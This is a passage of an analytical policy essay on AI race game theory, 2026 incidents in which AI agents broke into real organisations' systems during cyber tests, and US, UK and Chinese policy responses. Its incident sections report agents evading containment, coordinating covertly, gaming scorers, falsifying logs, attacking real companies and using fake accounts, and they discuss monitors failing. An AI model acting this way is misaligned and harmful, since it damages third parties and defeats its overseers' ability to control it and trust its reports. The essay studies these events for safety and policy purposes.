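Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed throughout a race. The danger grows as their technology moves further ahead of what is safe, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is stable and the firms cannot sustain a slower pace together. When it is intermediate, either outcome is possible, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both favour slowing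 down, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, in this model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to slow down together.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that much depends on whether the danger ends when the first system arrives. In its simulations, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause with safety research reduces this to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do. Those figures support Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety, but only if the lead is long enough, because the follower overtakes if the leader pauses alone for more than 12 months.

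Both countries can pause for longer if they pause together. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%, but only if the danger ends once the first country develops superintelligence. If the second country still develops its own, the risk is 79%. The first country's success is then almost worthless unless that country can also make the second country's system safe or stop its development.

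### The framings as choices of numbers

People who disagree about AI strategy often put different values into the same game. The table uses one set of values for each framing. In every row, W equals L and q equals r.

| Framing | Values | One state races alone | Both race | One state holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapon** | W = 100, D = 2,000, q = 1% | 79 | −20 | −119 |
| **General-purpose** | W = 5, D = 20, q = 10% | 2.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
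| **Danger-to-builder** | W = 100, D = 2,000, q = 50% | −950 | −1,000 | −1,050 |

The weapon framing sets q close to zero, so a state should race whatever its rival does. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay on the model by Roussel and colleagues, explains why this assumption is natural for people who think about conventional weapons. A missile mainly harms the enemy, and the danger to its owner comes from the enemy's response. Katzke and Futerman's objection, in the game's terms, is that a very large W also means a higher q and D.

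In the general-purpose framing, being first brings little advantage and people can contain most failures. Racing is still the better choice for each state, but little is at stake. L may even be negative, because countries that come second can benefit from better medicines and cheaper software. If a rival's success is worth 3 points to the other state, both score 1.6 by racing, which is better than holding back. Faster development is then good for both states, so there is no dilemma.

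The danger-to-builder framing makes q high. A high q does not by itself stop a state from racing against a rival that is certain to race, as long as r is no higher than q. But if the state thinks its rival is at least 5% likely to hold back, it should hold back too. Yudkowsky and Soares would put q close to 100%. At exactly 100%, every outcome except mutual restraint scores −2,000, so racing gains a state nothing even if its rival races.

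### When two states believe different things

Neither state knows the true values, so each acts on what it believes. Suppose one thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the other thinks it is 1%. The less worried state will race whatever the other does. If the more worried state knows this, it will race too, because racing gives it −200 and holding back gives it −290. Convincing the more worried state that the risk is 30% would make no difference, but an agreement could become possible if the less worried state came to believe the risk is above 4.8%.

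If the worried state also believes that a second racer would double the danger, it will hold back and let its rival race alone. The rival then expects to gain 79 points from the race, while the worried state expects to lose 290.

Two worried states can also race by mistake. Both may think the risk is 10%, but if each believes the other thinks it is 1%, each will expect a race and join it. So a government that fears a loss of control has a reason to tell its rivals about that fear, although the rivals may suspect a trick to slow them down. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger the same way, but they argue that cooperation would still require ways to share information and verify what each side is doing.

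A state may also believe AI is dangerous mainly in its rival's hands. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 10% chance of failing and its rival's has a 15% chance. By deploying first, it expects to cut the risk of losing 2,000 points by 5 percentage points, which is worth 100 points, as much as the whole prize. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the state that fears a catastrophe most may be the most eager to deploy. Each state can believe it is the safer developer, although at least one must be wrong. An accident that convinced them AI was more dangerous would then speed up the race, unless it also made them doubt their own systems.

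## What the 2026 incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems showed

Governments and companies had reason to revise such beliefs in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a developer asks a model to hack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof, to find out how dangerous the model could be. Developers switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do without them.

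### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in one test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

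Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, carried out their investigation at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they agree with Painter's last two figures but say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. They found more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' shared message board.

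Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without hacking the target. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it.

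OpenAI says a main cause of the attack was agents searching for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full administrator access to one group of machines.

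OpenAI missed several chances to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service.

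Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing, believing it had fixed the problem. On 8 July the agents set up a new message board by a different method. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

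Agents also tried to cover up their cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the evaluated records contained small falsifications. The agents' stated purpose was to mislead the scorer, not the people running the test, but false records can also mislead those people.

A few agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and left without joining in. One agent reasoned that its task did not authorise harm to real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whose instructions they accepted.

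These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their datasets also missed a small part of the activity.

### Cases at other developers

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and the company found a fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. According to the prompt in all four cases, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open.

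The four models behaved differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on.
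- An internal research model broke into a company's systems, then realised they were real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident involving Mythos 5, which its testers had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

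Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and reports emerged of a case at the Chinese developer Moonshot.

### Mistakes, instructions and misaligned conduct

In the best-documented cases, people made mistakes and models also did things that nobody had asked for.

| Case | How agents reached outside systems | What the instructions covered | What nobody asked for |
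|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | They broke out of an isolated test environment | Hacking a practice target | Unauthorised cooperation, attacks on Hugging Face and OpenAI, false records |
| **Anthropic (four cases)** | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Hacking a fictional target, with no stated limit on where to look | Attacks on real organisations, often despite signs that they were real |
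| **UK AI Security Institute** | Testers had allowed internet access | Hacking a simulated network | Actions against real people and organisations |

The instructions explain much of what Opus 4.7 did. It assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead far less often, so it had probably misunderstood its task in the original run. Attacking a real company without checking was still reckless.

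Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. In July, Anthropic called the model's incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model). The company also wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration and later retreated from that position, according to a list of criticisms discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

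By September Anthropic had concluded that its models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. The company replayed Mythos 5's run from different points and edited what the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The replays also made the internal research model look worse, because it kept attacking in most of them.

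OpenAI's agents were more plainly misaligned, because they broke out by themselves, without anyone having left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly cheated by looking for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. The training rewarded them for this, which is a case of goal misspecification.

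The companies' findings on concealment also differ. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases, and no coordination between agents. The findings may differ partly because each Claude model worked alone, while OpenAI's agents expected a scorer to read their records. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5, when questioned afterwards, admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

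### A fault, a weapon or a warning shot

People who see AI as a general-purpose technology can treat the incidents as engineering faults. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. OpenAI's later tests partly support him. When the company added the instructions and software that its customers' models run with, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

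Isolation from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. It offers less assurance in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

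A supporter of the weapon framing could see the same events as proof of offensive power. Without human direction, agents broke into the systems of two AI companies, one of which had built them. Hugging Face said that such agents let an attacker try many more routes and replace failed ones much faster. OpenAI warned that others may soon use similar abilities deliberately.

But no commander would want a weapon that behaved like these agents. OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target or know that an attack was under way, and the agents then attacked OpenAI too. If they had entered a Chinese ministry instead, China might have found an American attack that nobody in the United States knew about. The agents were small-scale examples of both Mitre's "wonder weapon" and his "artificial entity".

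OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", which fits the danger-to-builder framing, and the builder was among the victims. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Katzke and Futerman expect this sort of behaviour from a capable system with almost any goal.

Still, the incident was far from a loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the main model. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they had a larger plan. More worryingly, the attack on Hugging Face died down before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

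These readings overlap, since a fault that developers may be able to fix can also show what a more capable system could do. They lead to different policies only if people disagree about whether the fixes will keep working as models improve.

### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

It would be more useful to know how often agents try to break out when they cannot succeed than to count future break-ins, because better containment could prevent break-ins even if the models stayed the same. If attempts became rare as models grew more capable, the incidents would look like a fault that developers had learned to correct. The incidents would be a much more serious warning if attempts stayed common and only containment kept them from succeeding.

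In Anthropic's early results from a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. To find out, researchers would have to compare how a model acts when it suspects a test with how it acts when it is convinced that the setting is real, while making sure that the convincing setting could not harm anyone.

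The weapon framing depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that operators can direct such agents at a chosen target and stop them. Researchers could test this by giving agents an authorised target, ordering them to stop halfway through, and recording how often they obey. Reliable obedience in these tests would support the assumption.

The case that AI endangers its own builders would become much stronger if agents hid from their overseers to avoid correction, copied themselves to outside computers, or kept running after being ordered to stop. Anthropic reported that none of the models in its first three incidents tried to copy itself to an outside computer.

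### What outside reviewers concluded

Uuk and colleagues' October 2026 review of evidence for loss of control covered systems only up to mid-2025, so it could not include these incidents. It found two studies of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by unintended means. Both supported the concern, but neither confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions. None of the 19 studies reviewed rated highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

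OpenAI's incident fills part of that gap, because nobody staged it and the agents attacked a real company. It is weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is, because the agents in the test had impossible tasks, an instruction to hack and fewer safeguards than usual, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods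 would detect a higher risk.

This is good news about the models of July 2026, but it will not last if capabilities keep growing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from those models to be low. It added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

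Outsiders can check only some of this. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. METR later received much more information, but reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Competition can therefore limit what the public learns about safety even when a company cooperates with its reviewers.

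### Whether developers changed course

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to the escape. A second reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company moved staff to security and alignment work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

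The pause did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It had released Astra between the two pauses. The pauses are some evidence against Tan's prediction that an accident alone would not slow a race, since OpenAI acted without waiting for its rivals. But they lasted only weeks, and Tan was writing about states close to deploying AGI.

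OpenAI's new rules may matter more than the pauses. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. In November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for each stage from training to release. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

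These rules address real weaknesses, but a fast off switch would not have helped on 27 June, when staff saw the alert and decided to let the test continue. A rule that OpenAI announced in August addresses that problem more directly by putting the burden of proof on staff who want to continue. When they receive one of the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

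Other organisations also changed their practices. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and later set stricter requirements for outside partners. The UK AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. These changes make testing safer but do not limit how capable the next model will be.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies in September. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

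Such limits would hold capabilities back until safeguards caught up, which would address the reason METR gave for thinking the risk was low. Companies would first have to agree on how to measure capability and what counts as an adequate safeguard. They would also need a way to check their rivals' unreleased models, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

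## How national security officials have responded to loss-of-control warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology closed a survey of American national security practitioners on 15 July 2026, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and a day before the company announced it. The answers show what people with government experience thought about losing control of AI before the summer's incidents became public.

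Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Defense Department, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals.

The survey used a convenience sample. The researchers found respondents through professional contacts, asked them to suggest others, and offered each person $150. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, funded the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI an important policy issue are probably overrepresented.

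### Private estimates of losing control

The median respondent expected AGI by 2032 and a transition to superintelligence by 2038, although 20 respondents thought the transition would never happen. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%.

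The press release for the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports this result as 33% of respondents expecting AI to escape human control. In fact, 33% was the median probability that respondents gave, so half of them gave that figure or a higher one. The spread of answers implies that between a quarter and a half of them thought a loss of control more likely than not.

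It is less clear how bad an event the respondents had in mind. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is close to the strict definition of loss of control, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave out that condition when they describe the question. The respondents were also much less worried about mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must have thought that people could lose control of AI and mostly survive, or were thinking of something milder than a permanent loss. The 33% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of loss of control in the strict sense.

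The survey also asked how high a probability of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both this question and the one about how likely a catastrophe was. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than they considered acceptable, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it lower. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the first two groups to report that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

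That figure is accurate but easy to misread, because it represents about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample, and respondents whose estimate and limit fell in the same range may have found the risk just about acceptable. The Institute had hoped to find a modern counterpart to Compton's supposed threshold, but respondents did not agree on one. 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a number.

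### Misuse ranked first

Respondents also ranked the three greatest threats that AI posed to US national security. Of these respondents, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Only 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, and the same share included security flaws in AI systems.

People can think a loss of control fairly likely and still rank misuse first without contradicting themselves, perhaps because misuse seems closer. Of the 25 respondents who answered an optional section on chemical and biological weapons, a third thought AI was already making bioweapons meaningfully easier to develop, and another 37% expected this within two or three years. Ceding agency also covers only the passive route to losing control, so the 39% does not include everyone who worried about a system resisting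 its operators.

Control was more prominent in the answers about war. The most common military concern, which 62% put in their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond the ability of human commanders to keep up. Most respondents also supported firm limits on what AI may do:

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| **Only people may decide to use nuclear weapons** | 96% |
| **No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems** | 89% |
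| **No autonomous military action that could escalate between states** | 70% |
| **No autonomous cyber operations** | 67% |
| **No autonomous escalation of an operation** | 65% |
| **No lethal force without human authorisation** | 56% |
| **No AI in mass surveillance** | 52% |

Most of these limits require a human to make a decision, which would restrain a misaligned system as well as a reckless commander, as long as the system waits for the decision. The ban on autonomous cyber operations is the most relevant to the incidents of 2026, but it might not have prevented them, because nobody at OpenAI had ordered an operation against Hugging Face.

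Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, none was highly confident that people could regain control of a hacking system that had gone beyond its task, and 28% were somewhat confident. Another 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and the rest doubted that people could regain control or thought it might be impossible.

Only 10% of respondents said developers should give priority to AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what AGI means. They were more divided over pace, with 38% wanting to balance speed and safety, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. By contrast, Hegseth's instruction in January was to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of moving fast.

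In written answers, respondents complained that the government had no procedure for acting on a warning sign. They were also split on whether reliable signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. The government could therefore miss a warning sign, or recognise one and have no agreed way to respond.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, found similar doubts about institutions in a larger survey of foreign policy experts. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. Three quarters expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and respondents feared that AI companies would capture the governments meant to oversee them. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger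 for change.

The CFR survey's main results concern who will build frontier AI and who will govern it, so they cannot confirm the 33% estimate. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how much events such as a binding treaty or the nationalisation of a leading AI company would change respondents' forecasts. Even so, two groups of experts who answered different questions both doubted that governments were ready.

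### American policy from June to December 2026

The Trump administration had started work on frontier AI before the summer's incidents. In June the president signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which attributed American leadership in AI partly to the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. He told officials to draft a voluntary framework that would let the government examine powerful models before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to a House Republican Policy Committee summary of the same title (2026).

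White House staff went over the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the participants and links the talks to recent incidents of models going rogue. The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government tests the model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers.

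The White House did not publish the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official says the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a developer could train a model to score below a known threshold. The case for withholding the rest of the framework is weaker, and outsiders cannot check whether it covers anything besides hacking while it remains secret.

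As far as the public can tell, the framework addresses misuse. Its tests measure whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, not what the model tends to do. The results would still help somewhat against misalignment, because a misaligned model is more dangerous if it hacks well. But a review that begins a month before release comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

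Also in June, Trump directed the Pentagon to rewrite its main policy on autonomous weapons and to give soldiers and intelligence analysts frontier models sooner. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see this as part of a pattern in which his orders put adoption ahead of new restrictions. Faster adoption on its own addresses neither misuse nor misalignment, but the rewritten policy could still reduce misalignment risk if it required evidence that operators can stop a system in use.

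Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has publicly dismissed warnings about extinction. Early in September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, wrote on social media that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. His post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, when Michael addressed it at a defence industry conference. Claims Journal reported that Michael put the fear of human extinction in the same "doom loop" as fears of mass unemployment and of data centres, and attributed them all to a fear of change. He said that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce any harm.

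Michael was right that a popular post is not evidence of danger. But he explained why people might be afraid without saying why they were wrong, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations. It is also odd for a defence official to rely on the market to correct misalignment. The Pentagon does not leave the safety of nuclear weapons to the market, and in the dispute with Anthropic, Michael himself insisted that a supplier must not limit lawful military use. Market pressure might correct misalignment that customers notice, but it would not correct faults that a model hides or prevent damage that it does before anyone buys it.

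At the end of September Trump met AI executives and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Michael. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

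Trump told the task force to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. He also wanted it to consult consumers, religious organisations, companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. That mandate is broad enough to include misuse and misalignment, but the announcement mentioned neither. An intelligence director is well placed to find out what rivals are building and to protect American models from spies, but finding out whether an American model obeys its developer takes different expertise. The members the Associated Press listed did not include the head of the federal centre that tests AI models.

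The task force's name comes from another of Trump's executive orders, which directed federal agencies at the end of September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to match, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

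Renaming AI "superintelligence" addresses neither misuse nor misalignment, and it could make misalignment harder to discuss. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An ordinary spam filter fits that definition, so a promise not to build superintelligence would literally cover software that the Pentagon already uses every day. The definition also leaves out misalignment, because it mentions only the objectives that people give a system.

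Trump hinted at the older meaning on 4 December, when he explained why he preferred the new term. He said the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it. The remark shows some awareness that a system can be too powerful, but he did not connect it to any policy.

### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute works on both misuse and misalignment. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said at the time that it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, which are mostly forms of misuse. But its researchers continued to study whether AI systems could escape human control, and later that year it launched a fund for alignment research. In August 2026, it also published an account of an incident involving Claude Mythos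 5 during its own testing.

The UK AI Security Institute depends on American companies for access to their unreleased models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the Institute new models until the United States had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to be sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners.

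That request is a sensible precaution against theft, and it fits the weapon framing, in which the main question is who can get hold of a model. But it could increase the risk from misalignment. A second team of testers may notice behaviour that the first one missed, and the later they receive the model, the less time its developer has to fix what they find before release.

China's official documents refer to loss of control more directly than American policy does. In 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework that covered both misuse and the possibility that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. In 2025, the committee revised the framework and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance for developers and regulators and does not by itself make anyone liable for breaking it.

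In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

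Neither document proves that China would slow down. Officials can describe a danger without restricting the companies that create it, and a government that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to pause. Still, the essay is evidence that Chinese leaders have considered the risk, which could make two worried states less likely to race by mistake.

### Explanations for the gap

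The American policies are hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance of losing control within ten years. The survey may exaggerate what officials believe. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, and 239 of those invited did not complete the survey. If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them put the risk at 10% or higher. Even if everyone else invited would have put it below 10%, those 97 would be more than a quarter of the people invited. So the concern extends beyond a few eccentrics, though the researchers drew up the invitation list from their own contacts.

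Many respondents also do not make policy. The survey combines current officials with former ones and some people who never served in government, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between former officials who are worried and current ones who are not. Michael's public statements are consistent with this. The survey cannot show that the officials now in charge privately fear a loss of control and are ignoring it.

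A lack of technical expertise probably explains more. Respondents described senior officials who could not tell promotional claims from technical facts, and a government that could not test AI systems without help from the companies selling them. Respondents also worried that companies would use this dependence to shape policy in their own interest. A Commerce Department centre is supposed to provide independent testing, and in May it signed agreements with developers to evaluate models before and after release. But one director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By November, some of the centre's staff were reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

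This would help to explain why the August framework tests for hacking, since governments tend to measure what they already know how to measure. The NSA has long experience of judging whether a tool can break into a network, but no agency has comparable experience of judging what an AI system will pursue. Ignorance alone would not produce the confidence of Hegseth's strategy, however, because an official who admits to not understanding a system has a reason to demand more testing before using it.

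Fear of China gives officials a reason to hurry. Respondents ranked losing American technological superiority to an adversary's AI among their greatest military concerns, and 54% expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, while 7% expected it to make escalation less likely. An official who is sure that China will race may reasonably decide to race too, even while expecting a serious risk of losing control. Even so, 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Respondents had less faith in international coordination than in testing and technical safeguards as a way to prevent a catastrophe, so their support for arms control was probably cautious.

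The framing of AI may also matter, and the best evidence is a contrast within the survey. Respondents gave a median of 33% for a loss of control, yet put misuse far ahead of ceding agency when they ranked threats. Differences between respondents and policymakers cannot explain this, because both answers came from the same group. The phrase "threat to national security" may lead people to think first of an enemy, and so of misuse rather than a misaligned American system, which involves no enemy, at least until it acts.

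The contrast has other possible causes. Misuse may have ranked higher because it seemed more urgent, and the survey listed the options in the same order for everyone, which can favour options near the top. But some respondents raised the problem of framing unprompted. One wrote that the security community sees AI as "a tool to acquire" when it should see a strategic environment that changes deterrence, escalation and the time available for decisions. Even this view is mainly about relations between states, so an official could fully adopt it and plan for faster crises with China without asking whether the American AI systems involved would obey.

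## How legislators have responded to loss-of-control warnings

Congress could make the White House's voluntary tests compulsory and extend them from hacking to misalignment. A prominent 2024 Senate bill covered only what people might do with AI. Several later bills name loss of control, but their sponsors define the danger in very different ways, and none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

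### From misuse to loss of control

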